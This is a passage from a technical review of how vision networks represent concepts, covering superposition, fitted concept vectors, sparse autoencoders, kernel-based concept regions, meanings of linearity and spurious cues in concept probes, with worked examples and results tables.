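The first term is the strength of the feature itself. The rest is interference from other features whose directions aren't at right angles to $d_j$. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for this kind of decomposition: there are many more features than dimensions, any two directions overlap by at most a small amount $\delta$, and only a few features are active at once. If ten other features are active at strength 1 and each overlaps with $d_j$ by 0.1, the interference can reach 1, as much as the feature itself contributes at strength 1. If the overlaps have random signs, the interference is more typically about 0.3.

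For example, two filters can store three features: fur along (1, 0), brick along (0, 1) and water along (0.71, 0.71).

| At this position | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 1 + filter 2 | Filter 1 − filter 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Brick | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Water | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Fur and brick | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Filter 1 is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, in this case fur and water. No single filter detects water, but the sum of the two filters does, with a cutoff of 1.2. Fur has its own axis, but filter 1 minus filter 2 still separates it from water better (1 for fur, 0 for water) than filter 1 alone does (1 for fur, 0.71 for water). Superposition therefore predicts that combined detectors will work better than single filters, and that negative weights will be useful because they subtract interference.

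It also predicts that combined detectors will sometimes fail. Where fur and brick occur together, the sum falsely indicates water, and no choice of weights and cutoff can accept water while rejecting the other three rows. Such errors should be most common for concepts that overlap with many others, at positions where many features are active.

Net2Vec's gains over single filters fit this account, but they could also occur without superposition. If a layer had only 100 features, all at right angles to each other but none along an axis, fitted weights would still beat single filters. Evidence for superposition would require finding more separately readable features than there are filters.

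### Searching for better directions without labels

Fitted detectors find only concepts that somebody has labelled. O'Mahony and colleagues instead start from a single filter and try to split it up. They use Inception-v3, mostly a late layer with 2,048 filters, and 130 ImageNet images per class. For a given filter, they take the 100 images with the strongest average response and group them by the distance between their activations in the whole layer. They drop outliers and groups of fewer than five images. The average activation of each remaining group, scaled to length 1, is a concept vector.

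Filter 35, for example, responds to apples, sports scenes and three images with a net-like pattern. The method produces one vector for apples and one for sports, and discards the net-like images because there are too few of them. Filter 1 responds to underwater scenes. The method produces either a single vector for these or separate vectors for general underwater scenes and scuba divers, depending on the distance at which it merges groups. The number of concepts it finds in a filter therefore depends partly on the distance the user chooses.

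Eight people, three of them experts, judged concept vectors from the layer's first eight filters. In four questions, they always correctly picked out the image that belonged to another vector from the same filter. In other questions, they agreed with a suggested label 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the groups are coherent, though it comes from few people and only from top images. O'Mahony and colleagues also report that images in a group lie much closer to their concept vector than to the filter's axis. This had to be true because the scaled average is by definition the direction with the largest average projection for those images.

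Klindt and colleagues searched an entire layer at once. The layer had 256 units and came early in a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They averaged each unit's responses over each image, grouped the images by these averages using k-means clustering, and took each cluster's centre as a direction. They scored each direction by the average similarity between its five top images, using a perceptual measure that compares images through another trained network. They call this score the interpretability index.

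The cluster directions averaged −0.0159 on the index, in arbitrary units where higher is better. They scored higher than the single units and than the standard methods of principal component analysis, independent component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation. The best sparse autoencoder, a method described below, averaged −0.0188. The results were about the same for 128, 256 and 512 clusters. Superposition would allow 512 directions, twice the number of units, but K-means always returns as many clusters as the user asks for, so getting 512 clusters is not in itself evidence of superposition.

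To validate the similarity measure, Klindt and colleagues used answers from an earlier experiment in which people saw example images for a unit and guessed which of two new images would also excite it. The measure predicted people's choices with an area under the curve of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It worked best in early layers, so they chose an early layer. The index suits clustering particularly well because K-means groups images with similar activations, and the index gives higher scores to directions whose top images are similar. In some of their further analyses, they scored images by distance from the cluster's centre, which isn't a weighted sum.

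The clusters were more interpretable than single units even in an untrained network, so this advantage can't by itself be evidence of how training stores concepts. Training did change what the directions picked out, from simple properties such as colour to the class of the object.

### Looking for a better rotation

Bau and colleagues drew $Q$ at random, whereas Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas searched for a good one in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023). They reasoned that a position in an image can belong to a car, a plane or the sky but not to all three, so in a good set of axes only a few detectors should accept each position.

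They start from the filters' own axes and keep the directions at right angles throughout. Detector $i$ gives position $p$ a value $y_{p,i}$ between 0 and 1, based on a weighted sum and a learned cutoff. Dividing by the total over all detectors gives shares $q_{p,i}$, and the main loss is their average entropy,

$$-\sum_i q_{p,i} \log_2 q_{p,i}.$$

Shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.57, while three equal shares have 1.58, so the loss is lower when a position belongs mostly to one detector. A second loss makes the strongest detector respond confidently, a third penalises detectors that rarely respond, and a fourth widens the margin between accepted and rejected positions.

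Doumanoglou and colleagues then labelled the directions with Broden and added up the validation scores in two ways. $S^1$ is the sum of all the detectors' IoU scores, while $S^2$ includes only the best detector for each concept. In a ResNet18 trained on scenes, the learned directions scored higher than the filters on both measures. In a VGG16 trained on ImageNet, they scored higher on $S^1$ but about the same on $S^2$. Without the third loss, $S^1$ fell well below the filters' score in both networks.

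So the axes that training produces are better than random ones but probably not the best available. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the filters had to use the 0.5% threshold while the learned directions had their own cutoffs. Scoring the filters with learned cutoffs too would separate the effect of the rotation from that of the threshold.

Doumanoglou and colleagues also compared their learned axes with 660 linear classifiers fitted to labelled objects and parts. The classifiers covered far more distinct concepts and scored much higher on $S^2$. They scored lower on $S^1$ because they had only one direction per concept, while several of the learned axes could match the same concept. Doumanoglou and colleagues take this to suggest that some concepts may occupy more than one direction.

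The layers had only 512 filters, so the 660 fitted vectors couldn't all be at right angles. They came close:

| Network | Mean angle | Standard deviation | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 85.67° | 3.77° | 45.5° | 99.5° |
| VGG16 | 88.23° | 2.84° | 57.71° | 100.0° |

This is the arrangement that superposition predicts, with more directions than filters and little overlap. Doumanoglou and colleagues see it as support for their view that interpretable directions should be at right angles. But the angles between random vectors in 512 dimensions would be much the same, with a mean of 90° and a standard deviation of about 2.5°. The 660 comes from the list of labels, and the angles don't show how many of those classifiers work well. The smallest angles are more informative. Random vectors would practically never come within 46° of each other, so some concepts clearly share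 much of their direction. A later method by Doumanoglou and other colleagues learns pairs of encoding and decoding directions instead of a single set of axes.

### Sparse autoencoders

A rotation can't produce more directions than there are filters. A sparse autoencoder can. It is a small network that takes a layer's activations $e$, computes a longer list of features $z$ and tries to rebuild the activations from them:

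$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}(e - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat e = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}.$$

Training reduces the difference between $e$ and $\hat e$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. With ReLU as $\sigma$, each feature is a combined detector with a learned cutoff. It is fitted to help reconstruct the activations, not to match a label. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction.

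Most recent work with sparse autoencoders studies transformers, so its results apply to convolutional filters only by analogy. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) covers the image encoder DINOv2, the image generator Stable Diffusion and the vision-language model LLaVA, and reports interpretable features. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on image patches from CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. They required the first features in the list to reconstruct the activations on their own, and did the same for progressively longer portions of the list, so that early features become general and later ones specific. Five online workers rated each of about 1,000 features, and Wittenmayer and colleagues report that the features were highly consistent.

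The images that most activate a feature are again a weak test. According to *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), they work only for features that respond to a particular place in the image and can mislead for other features.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, return to human labels to evaluate autoencoders trained on CLIP and DINOv2. They count a feature as active if it is above zero and compare it with each labelled attribute by the F1 score, which combines the share of the feature's responses that are correct with the share of the attribute's examples that it finds. They also build groups by adding one feature at a time, each chosen to cover examples that the group has missed. A group counts as active if any of its members is.

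The groups consistently matched the labels better than single features did, so combinations are still needed with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder may split "dog" into separate features for different breeds, which cover the concept only when combined. The "any member" rule suits this case, but not the example that Klotz and colleagues give, in which one feature detects stripes and another detects bellies, because both would have to be active for "striped belly".

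Larger autoencoders have more features, so they match labels better by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. They also made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as they should. Of all the measures they tried, only these two reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. This resembles the result from Klindt and colleagues' untrained network.

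Adding features improved the match with labels but tended to worsen the response to changed images. Klotz and colleagues recommend a moderate number. Researchers choose the number of features in an autoencoder, so having more features than dimensions doesn't show that the network itself stores that many.

Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether the usual measures agree. They had one model caption each patch of an image. A language model then read the captions alongside a feature's responses for five images and described what the feature detects. A language model used that description to predict the feature's responses on five other top images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses. They validated the score in a user study and applied it to three image encoders, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, on three datasets.

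The established measures, including reconstruction quality, sparsity and overlap between directions, did not correlate with this score or with one another. An autoencoder can therefore meet all three conditions for superposition and still have features that people can't make sense of. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that the conditions may be necessary, but are not sufficient, for directions to match human concepts.

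## Is a concept one direction? How its activations are distributed

Klotz and colleagues had to use groups of autoencoder features to match a single human label well. A fitted concept vector has to match the label with one direction. The points in filter space where its weighted sum equals the cutoff form a flat boundary. Using a single vector therefore assumes that all instances of the concept lie on one side of that boundary, though not necessarily close together, and that everything else lies on the other.

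Suppose two filters have activations (4, 0) for nearby cars and (0, 4) for distant ones. With a weight of 1 on each filter, both kinds of car get a sum of 4. If trucks lie at (1, 1), their sum is 2, and a cutoff of 3 separates them from all the cars, even though the cars form two clusters. But if trucks lie at (2, 2), halfway between the clusters, their weighted sum is the average of the two car sums, whatever the weights. At least one kind of car then scores no higher than the trucks, so no cutoff can accept both kinds of car and reject the trucks.

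A third filter could solve the problem. If it responded to cargo beds, trucks might lie at (2, 2, 3) and cars at (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0). Weights of 1, 1 and −1 would then give 1 for trucks and 4 for cars. Layers have hundreds of filters, so finding two clusters of cars doesn't show that one vector fails unless something else lies between them in every direction the weights could use.

### One vector for each image

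Mikriukov and colleagues looked for such clusters in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, using vectors fitted to single images. They found that a vector fitted to as few as 50 to 100 images already averages out the less common forms of a concept. Their method has six steps:

1. Take one image and the labelled outline of the concept, and resize the outline and the layer's activation maps to 100 × 100 pixels.
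2. Start with all weights at zero and adjust them in 50 rounds of gradient descent, until the weighted sum of the maps matches the outline as well as possible.
3. Repeat this for every image, which gives one vector per image and concept.
4. Treat every vector as its own cluster and keep merging clusters, each time choosing the merger that adds least to the variance within clusters. The result is a tree with single vectors at the bottom and one large cluster at the top.
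5. Cut the tree into clusters. Several clusters of one concept suggest sub-concepts, and a cluster that mixes concepts suggests an overlap.
6. Average the vectors in a cluster to get a detector that also works on new images.

They applied the method to six networks: three convolutional networks (YOLOv5, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet), two transformers (ViT and SWIN), and DETR, which combines both types. YOLOv5 and DETR locate objects in street scenes and other everyday photographs, while the other four classify ImageNet images. The test images came from MS COCO (3,212 labelled regions of people, vehicles and animals), PASCAL VOC (2,147 regions) and 165 photographs of capybaras, which none of the networks had seen in training.

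In both object locators, the vectors for "car" fell into three groups, for near, mid-distance and distant cars. The four classifiers showed only the near and mid-distance groups. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that ImageNet contains few distant objects and that the classifiers' later layers have too coarse a grid to show them. They chose by hand where to cut the tree, so the number of groups depends partly on that choice.

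To measure overlap, they clustered the vectors of all concepts together and computed the purity, the share of vectors that belong to the most common concept in their cluster. The table gives purity on MS COCO for three layers of each network. It also gives the average IoU of the vectors, each measured on the image it was fitted to, as a range over a larger selection of layers.

| Network | IoU on own image | Purity, middle layer | Purity, deep layer | Purity, last layer |
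|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.55–0.70 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| EfficientNet | 0.55–0.67 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| DETR | 0.66–0.77 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| ViT | 0.55–0.69 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| SWIN | 0.02–0.65 | – | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Even in DETR's best layer, 52% of the vectors are in a cluster where another concept is more common. Purity is higher on PASCAL VOC, which has simpler scenes, but is still at most 0.72. In the classifiers, purity is highest in the last layer, so concepts seem to separate as the network gets closer to classifying the object.

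Cars, trucks and buses overlapped in all six networks, as did buses and trains, and cats and dogs. When Mikriukov and colleagues inspected the mixed vehicle clusters, they found two causes in the labels. Some regions were labeled both "car" and "truck", and "truck" covers vans, pickups and semi-trailers.

#### What the clusters consist of

These clusters group weight vectors, and the activations may cluster differently. Each vector only has to separate a concept from the rest of one photograph. The vectors for "car" and "truck" can therefore be nearly identical, as with "dog" and "cat" in Net2Vec, even if another weighted sum easily separates cars from trucks.

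Conversely, two identical cars can get different vectors if one stands on grass and the other in a car park. Mikriukov and colleagues made use of this when they searched for the vectors closest to that of a cat beside a monitor, and mostly found other cats beside monitors. In three of the networks, the vectors for "boat" and "elephant" overlapped, apparently because both often appear near water. A group of vectors may therefore reflect a type of background as much as a type of car.

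The fit itself also adds some variation. AlexNet's conv5, for example, has more filters than positions, so many vectors could match the outline in a single image equally well. A high IoU on that image is therefore weak evidence that the layer represents the concept. Mikriukov and colleagues argue that a linear model is too simple to overfit, but this argument is much weaker when the model has more weights than data points.

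They also tested the vectors' stability by adding random noise to the images, with a standard deviation of 10% of the maximum pixel value. The correlation between the vectors with and without noise ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, depending on the layer. Most of the structure survives the noise, but some of the distance between two vectors is unrelated to sub-concepts.

The loss function may be part of the cause. Mikriukov and colleagues use the Net2Vec formula without logarithms and treat it as the loss that Fong and Vedaldi used, so the missing logarithms are somewhat less likely to be a printing error. They acknowledge that this loss can leave the weights stuck at poor values. In most layers, between 0.1% and 10.2% of fits ended with an IoU of zero, but 22.2% did in one layer of YOLOv5 and 96.7% did in an early layer of SWIN. Very small objects and labelling errors caused some of these failures.

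#### Several vectors against one

If a concept really needs several directions, several vectors should detect it better than one. Mikriukov and colleagues compared their vectors with Net2Vec and with single filters, using the IoU for each image in each of the six networks:

| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Vector fitted to the test image itself | best, by a wide margin in earlier layers |
| Best-matching cluster average | equal to Net2Vec or slightly better |
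| Net2Vec, all filters | better than the overall average |
| Average of all vectors for the concept | about equal to Net2Vec with 16 filters |
| Single filter | worst |

The top result is an upper limit, because its detector had access to the correct outline. Using the best cluster average for each image gave little or no advantage over Net2Vec's single fitted vector. So although the clusters exist, one direction seems to detect these objects almost as well as several.

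That conclusion is provisional, because an average of vectors is not the best vector for a cluster. Fitting Net2Vec separately to near and distant cars would be a better test. The single filters were also at an unusual disadvantage, because Mikriukov and colleagues put each filter's response through a sigmoid and kept values above ½. Each filter therefore marked every position where its response was positive, instead of only the strongest 0.5%.

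### Regions instead of directions

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) instead give up the flat boundary in *Concept Activation Regions*. They argue that nothing pushes a network to put a concept on one side of a flat boundary if it was never trained on that concept. Their example is a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its last layer computes a weighted sum for each animal, so training pushes the network to make the four animals linearly separable. But if the four clusters form a square with the striped animals, tigers and zebras, at opposite corners, no straight line separates them from the lions and cows.

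This can happen in a plane but is less likely in a real layer. In three dimensions, a flat boundary can divide four tight clusters into any two groups, as long as the clusters don't all lie in one plane. The same holds for 200 tight clusters in 199 or more dimensions, unless they are arranged in an unusual way. A failure of linear separation in a large layer therefore suggests that the clusters are spread out and overlap, or that they have such an arrangement.

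Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the boundary with a rule based on nearness. A kernel $\kappa(h, h')$ is a function that is large when the activations $h$ and $h'$ are close together and small when they are far apart. With $N$ examples $h_n^+$ that show the concept and $N$ examples $h_n^-$ that don't, the concept density at $h$ is

$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h_n^+) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h_n^-).$$

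The concept activation region is roughly where this density is positive. In the car example, let $\kappa(h,h') = e^{-\|h-h'\|^2/4}$, with one near car at (4, 0), one distant car at (0, 4) and two trucks at (2, 2). The density is 0.36 at either car and −0.86 at the trucks, so the region includes both cars and excludes the trucks between them.

Computing the density requires comparing each new point with every example, so in practice Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a support vector classifier, which uses the same kernel but keeps only the examples that determine the boundary. They prove that rotating the layer's activations doesn't change the result if the kernel depends only on distance.

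They tested the method on three networks, one each for recognising handwritten digits, abnormal heartbeats and 200 species of bird. The bird network is an Inception-v3, and its 112 concepts are attributes such as wing colour. For each concept, they fitted a region and a linear CAV to 200 examples with the concept and 200 without it, then tested both on 100 new examples. The regions were substantially more accurate than the linear CAVs, especially in the last layers.

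Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute the larger gap to earlier layers having more dimensions, which makes flat boundaries easier to find there. But a good flat boundary may still exist in the last layers. Inception-v3's final features have 2,048 dimensions, enough for a flat boundary to separate almost any 400 training examples, whatever their labels. If the linear detector then fails on new images, it may have had too few examples to find a good boundary. Repeating the test with more examples would show whether the gap closes.

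They also report how well each method describes the relation between classes and concepts. The region score is the share of a class's images that fall inside the region. The CAV score is the share of images for which a small step along the CAV raises the network's prediction of the class. They correlated both with the share of the class's images that people had labelled with the concept:

| Network | Region score | CAV score |
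|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

The region score does far better than the CAV score, but the comparison is uneven. The region score measures how often the concept is present, which is also what the human labels record. The CAV score measures how the prediction changes with the concept, and a class can contain the concept in every image without the network relying on it. A fair comparison would set the region score against the number of images that fall on the concept's side of a linear detector's boundary.

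Concept Gradients, from Bai and colleagues (2023), keep the question about the prediction and drop the linear detector. Let $g(h)$ be any smooth function that estimates how strongly a concept is present and $f(h)$ the network's score for a class. For a single concept, the concept gradient is

$$\frac{\nabla g(h)\cdot\nabla f(h)}{\|\nabla g(h)\|^2},$$

which estimates how much the class score changes for each unit of change in the concept. If $g$ is a weighted sum with weights $w$, its gradient is $w$ everywhere, and the formula becomes the sensitivity along a CAV divided by $\|w\|^2$. If $g$ is non-linear, the direction can differ from one image to the next, so a nearby car and a distant car can each have their own.

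### Does a flexible detector learn the concept itself?

The main advantage of a weighted sum is that it is too weak to detect much unless the network has already done most of the computation needed, and a flexible detector loses this advantage. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, restrict their theory to linear detectors for this reason. If a network maps every image to a different point, a powerful enough detector could memorise which points belong to which concept.

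Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their detectors on new images, which rules out plain memorisation. They also compared each detector with detectors trained on shuffled labels. Nearly all of them did significantly better, except for some bird concepts in two earlier layers of Inception-v3. But a detector can pass both tests even if it, rather than the network, does most of the processing needed to recognise the concept. For example, a kernel classifier could probably recognise a loop in a handwritten digit from the raw pixels, without any network.

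A better reply is that the regions seem to become more accurate with depth, even though later layers can't contain any information about the image that earlier layers lack. If the accuracy came entirely from the detector, it should be about as high in the earlier layers. The improvement suggests that the network has moved images with the same concept closer together. A comparison with raw pixels and with an untrained network of the same design would show how much of the accuracy is due to training.

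The layer also affects whether a detector should be restricted to a flat boundary. The network computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features in the last layer before the output, so a linear detector can do about as much with those features as the rest of the network can. Earlier layers are followed by layers with ReLU functions, which can combine several flat boundaries into a curved one. A linear detector might therefore miss a concept that the network uses. A kernel detector can find such a concept, but it can just as well find one that the network doesn't use.

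### Three meanings of "linear"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "linear", which researchers use for three different properties. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, distinguish them as follows:

- **Linear separability:** a flat boundary separates images with the concept from images without it. Net2Vec and CAVs test this.
- **A constant direction of change:** changing only the concept always moves the image's point in the same direction, though not necessarily by the same distance.
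- **Additive composition:** changing only the concept always adds the same vector. The point for an image is then a sum of one vector for each of its properties, such as "kitchen" plus "dirty".

A made-up example with two features shows the difference. In every row, a cutoff of 1 on the second feature separates clean from dirty.

| | Carpet, clean → dirty | Kitchen, clean → dirty |
|---|---|---|
| Separable only | (0, 0) → (0, 2) | (2, 0) → (4, 2) |
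| Constant direction as well | (0, 0) → (0, 2) | (2, 0) → (2, 4) |
| Additive as well | (0, 0) → (0, 2) | (2, 0) → (2, 2) |

However, additive composition doesn't guarantee separability. If the only feature were 0 for clean carpets, 1 for dirty carpets, 2 for clean kitchens and 3 for dirty kitchens, dirt would always add 1, but no cutoff would separate clean from dirty. To be separable, the properties need directions that don't interfere with each other.

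According to Sonthalia and colleagues, earlier work has largely confirmed linear separability for many modern vision models. They tested the direction of change themselves in 46 models, including ResNets, other convolutional networks and transformers. For each image, they used a single list of features from the end of the network, which describes the whole image. In convolutional networks, this list contains the average response of each filter, as in Net2Vec's classification detector.

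They studied ten changes, each in several settings. For the change from two to three, the settings were handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and dots. Within each setting, they matched every image of a two with a similar image of a three and computed the difference between their features. They then measured the cosine similarity between each difference and the average of the others. To test whether the direction carries over between settings, they compared the differences in one setting with the average difference in another. In both tests, they checked whether the similarity was significantly higher than for random pairs of images.

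| Change | Images per value and setting | Significant within a setting | Significant across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → horse | about 151 | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Young → old | 74 | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| Foggy → sunny | 30 | 99.6% | 85.5% |
| Ancient → modern | 30 | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| Bright → dark | 30 | 99.5% | 77.2% |
| Ripe → unripe | 30 | 100.0% | 68.5% |
| Clean → dirty | 30 | 99.5% | 51.8% |
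| Two → three | 100 | 100.0% | 46.9% |
| Cooked → raw | 30 | 97.8% | 44.7% |
| Dry → wet | 30 | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| All | | 99.1% | 52.2% |

A significant result within a setting shows little more than that the two digits have different averages. The average difference is the average of the threes minus the average of the twos, no matter how the images are paired, and whenever these averages differ, the individual differences tend to point the same way. The similarities are also moderate. In a transformer trained with labels, the cosine similarity for handwritten digits is 0.45, an angle of 63°.

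The results across settings are more informative. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that dogs and horses keep their shape in photographs and sketches, and that wrinkles indicate age on both faces and hands, while a written 3 and three fingers share no such visual cue. Having more images also makes it easier for a result to count as significant, which gave "dog → horse" an advantage over the changes with only 30 images. The number of images can't explain all the differences, though, since "two → three" had more images than "young → old" and did much worse.

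Training also matters. For "two → three", the transformer trained with labels had no detectable common direction in 8 of 12 comparisons between settings, while CLIP had one in all 12. But CLIP's similarities were only 0.08 to 0.29 across settings, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within a setting. The captions in CLIP's training data can use the word "three" for both digits and fingers, which may be why CLIP's directions for the two are similar at all.

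Uselis and colleagues tested additive composition in CLIP, SigLIP (a similar model) and DINO, which learned from images without captions. They used artificial image collections in which properties such as shape, size, colour and position vary independently. They averaged the features of all images with the same value of a property to get one vector per value, then predicted each image's features by adding up the vectors for its values. These sums explained 40% to 60% of the variance, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline, so composition is only partly additive. They measured this after removing all variation that linear detectors for the properties don't use, so the sums would probably explain less of the variance in the full features.

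The vectors for different properties were also close to perpendicular. Changes in one property had an average cosine similarity of about 0.54 with each other and 0.09 to 0.12 with changes in other properties. In an untrained network, the similarity between different properties was 0.32. Models with more additive features also recognised unseen combinations of properties more accurately. Uselis and colleagues prove that perfect, stable recognition of such combinations requires additive features with perpendicular changes. Their proof covers only properties with two values and idealised training, and no model they tested meets the requirement.

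### Which concepts need more than one direction

None of these experiments shows that detecting a whole category of concept requires more than one direction. Mikriukov and colleagues found several clusters for the objects they studied, but using several vectors helped little. Crabbé and van der Schaar found detectors that outperformed linear ones on bird attributes, but they report only overall accuracy, not which attributes benefited. Neither work tested Broden's materials or scenes as separate categories, so some materials could still have scored low in Net2Vec because they need more than one direction.

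The concepts most likely to lack a single direction are properties that look different in different things, such as "wet", "raw" or a number. Their direction often changes from one setting to another, whereas the directions for objects and age mostly carry over, at least in part. A single detector can still work when a concept has separate directions. If twos lie at (0, 0), threes written as digits at (1, 0) and threes shown with fingers at (0, 1), the sum of the two features detects both kinds of three with a cutoff of 0.5. A vector learned only from digits, (1, 0), would miss the threes shown with fingers, so in this case the choice of training images would matter more than the number of directions.

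A property with many values may need more than one direction. Uselis and colleagues found that ordered or continuous properties, such as size and position, take up at most four dimensions and often no more than two. Properties with unordered values, such as shape, take up more. Each value may still have its own linear detector, so "square" and "heart" can each be one direction even though "shape" is not.

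## Controls: does the detector respond to the concept or to what accompanies it?

A detector for "horse" may respond to grass instead, because most photographed horses stand on it. Ordinary test accuracy can't reveal this, because the test images contain grass too.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) looked for spurious cues in detectors for 148 objects. These were all the Broden objects that appear in at least 150 images and cover at least 1% of the image area. For each object, they fitted a CAV to activations from a late layer of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They used logistic regression, a linear classifier, with 50 images that contained the object and 50 that didn't, then tested the CAV on 100 new images of each kind.

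### Why 100 images are always separable

With the usual input of 224 × 224 pixels, layers in this part of ResNet50 produce 100,352 responses per image, counting every filter at every position. The CAV has a weight for each of them, plus a bias $b$. To classify all the training images correctly, it is enough to solve

$$v \cdot z_i + b = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 100,$$

where $z_i$ contains the responses to image $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the object is present and −1 if it isn't. These are 100 equations with 100,353 unknowns. Unless the responses to one image happen to be an exact combination of the responses to the others, there is a solution for every possible set of labels, including labels chosen by tossing a coin.

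All 148 objects were perfectly separable on the training images, but this is not evidence that the layer represents any of them. Averaging each filter over all positions wouldn't change this, because hundreds of weights would remain.

There are also infinitely many solutions. Adding to the weights a vector at right angles to all 100 training images leaves the training results unchanged but may change the results for new images. The solution found depends on the fitting procedure. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that Adam produced very different weights from ordinary stochastic gradient descent, even on the same data with the same loss.

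### A detector trained on another detector's mistakes

Their main experiment has four steps, here for "horse":

1. Fit a CAV to 50 images with a horse and 50 without one.
2. Run this detector on further images without a horse, and collect 50 that it wrongly accepts.
3. Fit a second CAV to separate these false positives from the original 50 images without a horse.
4. Test both detectors on the same new images.

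The second detector was trained without any labelled horses. Averaged over the 148 objects, its accuracy was still 74%, compared with 81% for the first detector and 50% for guessing. The mean cosine similarity between the two detectors' vectors was 0.62, which is higher than any value Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues list for two different objects. The highest of those was 0.54, for "countertop" and "toilet", while "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. They conclude that a significant part of the first detector's accuracy comes from spurious correlations.

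The experiment is a good reason not to rely on accuracy. If a detector can reach 74% without any examples of the concept, another detector's 81% is weak evidence that it has learned the concept itself.

The second detector keeps 24 of the first one's 31 percentage points above chance, but this 77% doesn't measure how much of the first detector's performance is spurious. The second detector was trained on images selected using the first, so it can learn whatever the first responds to, including the concept itself.

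A "dog" detector that responded only to muzzles and fur, and ignored backgrounds, would produce false positives on cats, foxes and horses. A second detector could learn to respond to muzzles and fur from these animals and then recognise dogs quite well. The accuracies might be much like those in the experiment, even if neither detector used the background.

The false positives that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues show suggest that detectors respond sometimes to the concept and sometimes to what accompanies it. The "car" detector seems to respond to roads and buildings, and the "building" detector to the sky, but the "dog" detector seems to respond to features of living animals, which dogs themselves have. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call a feature spurious if it predicts the concept but isn't causally necessary for it. By that definition even fur may be spurious, since a hairless dog is still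 a dog. Some false positives may also contain the object without a label, because the collections in Broden don't all label the same things.

The cosine similarity is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Images selected for scoring highly along a vector $v$ have an average activation further along $v$ than the other images do. If activations varied equally and independently in all directions, then with enough images the difference between the two averages would point along $v$, even if $v$ were a random direction. The two detectors also share their 50 negative images, which probably makes them more alike. Repeating steps 2 and 3 from a vector fitted to random labels would show how much similarity the procedure creates by itself.

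Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also subtracted the shared part from the first vector:

$$v_{\text{cured}} = v_1 - (v_1 \cdot v_2)\,v_2,$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two vectors, scaled to length 1. They then generated images that match each vector as closely as possible. The image for the original "car" vector contains what look like vegetation and stretches of road, which are much fainter in the image for the corrected vector. This supports their view that part of what the vectors share is background. But the subtraction would also remove any genuine features that the two have in common, such as muzzles in the case of "dog".

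### Three measures of alignment

A better test is to change the accompanying cue while keeping the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures of how well a vector represents the intended concept.

The first, hard accuracy, is the accuracy on images with a new background. If $m$ is a mask with the value 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and $r$ is a random image without the object, the new image is

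$$\tilde{x} = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot r,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. A horse might now stand in a kitchen. A detector that relies on grass should fail on such images.

The second measure is a segmentation score. The detector's output is a sum over positions, so it is possible to calculate how much each position contributes. With $H \times W$ positions, the contribution of position $p$ is

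$$\phi_p = \frac{b}{HW} + \sum_k v_{k,p}\, z_{k,p},$$

where $k$ runs over the filters. The score is the share of all positive contributions that lies on the object, averaged over $N$ images:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\sum_p m_{i,p}\,\max(\phi_{i,p}, 0)}{\sum_p \max(\phi_{i,p}, 0)}.$$

If the positive contributions at four positions are 3, 1, 4 and 2, and the object covers the first two, the score for that image is (3 + 1)/(3 + 1 + 4 + 2) = 0.4.

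The third measure tests robustness to changes that leave the object in place: flipping the image, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background. If the change alters the layer's responses by $\Delta z$, robustness is

$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|v \cdot \Delta z_i|}{\|\Delta z_i\|}.$$

It is 1 if the responses change only at right angles to the vector, and 0 if they change only along it.

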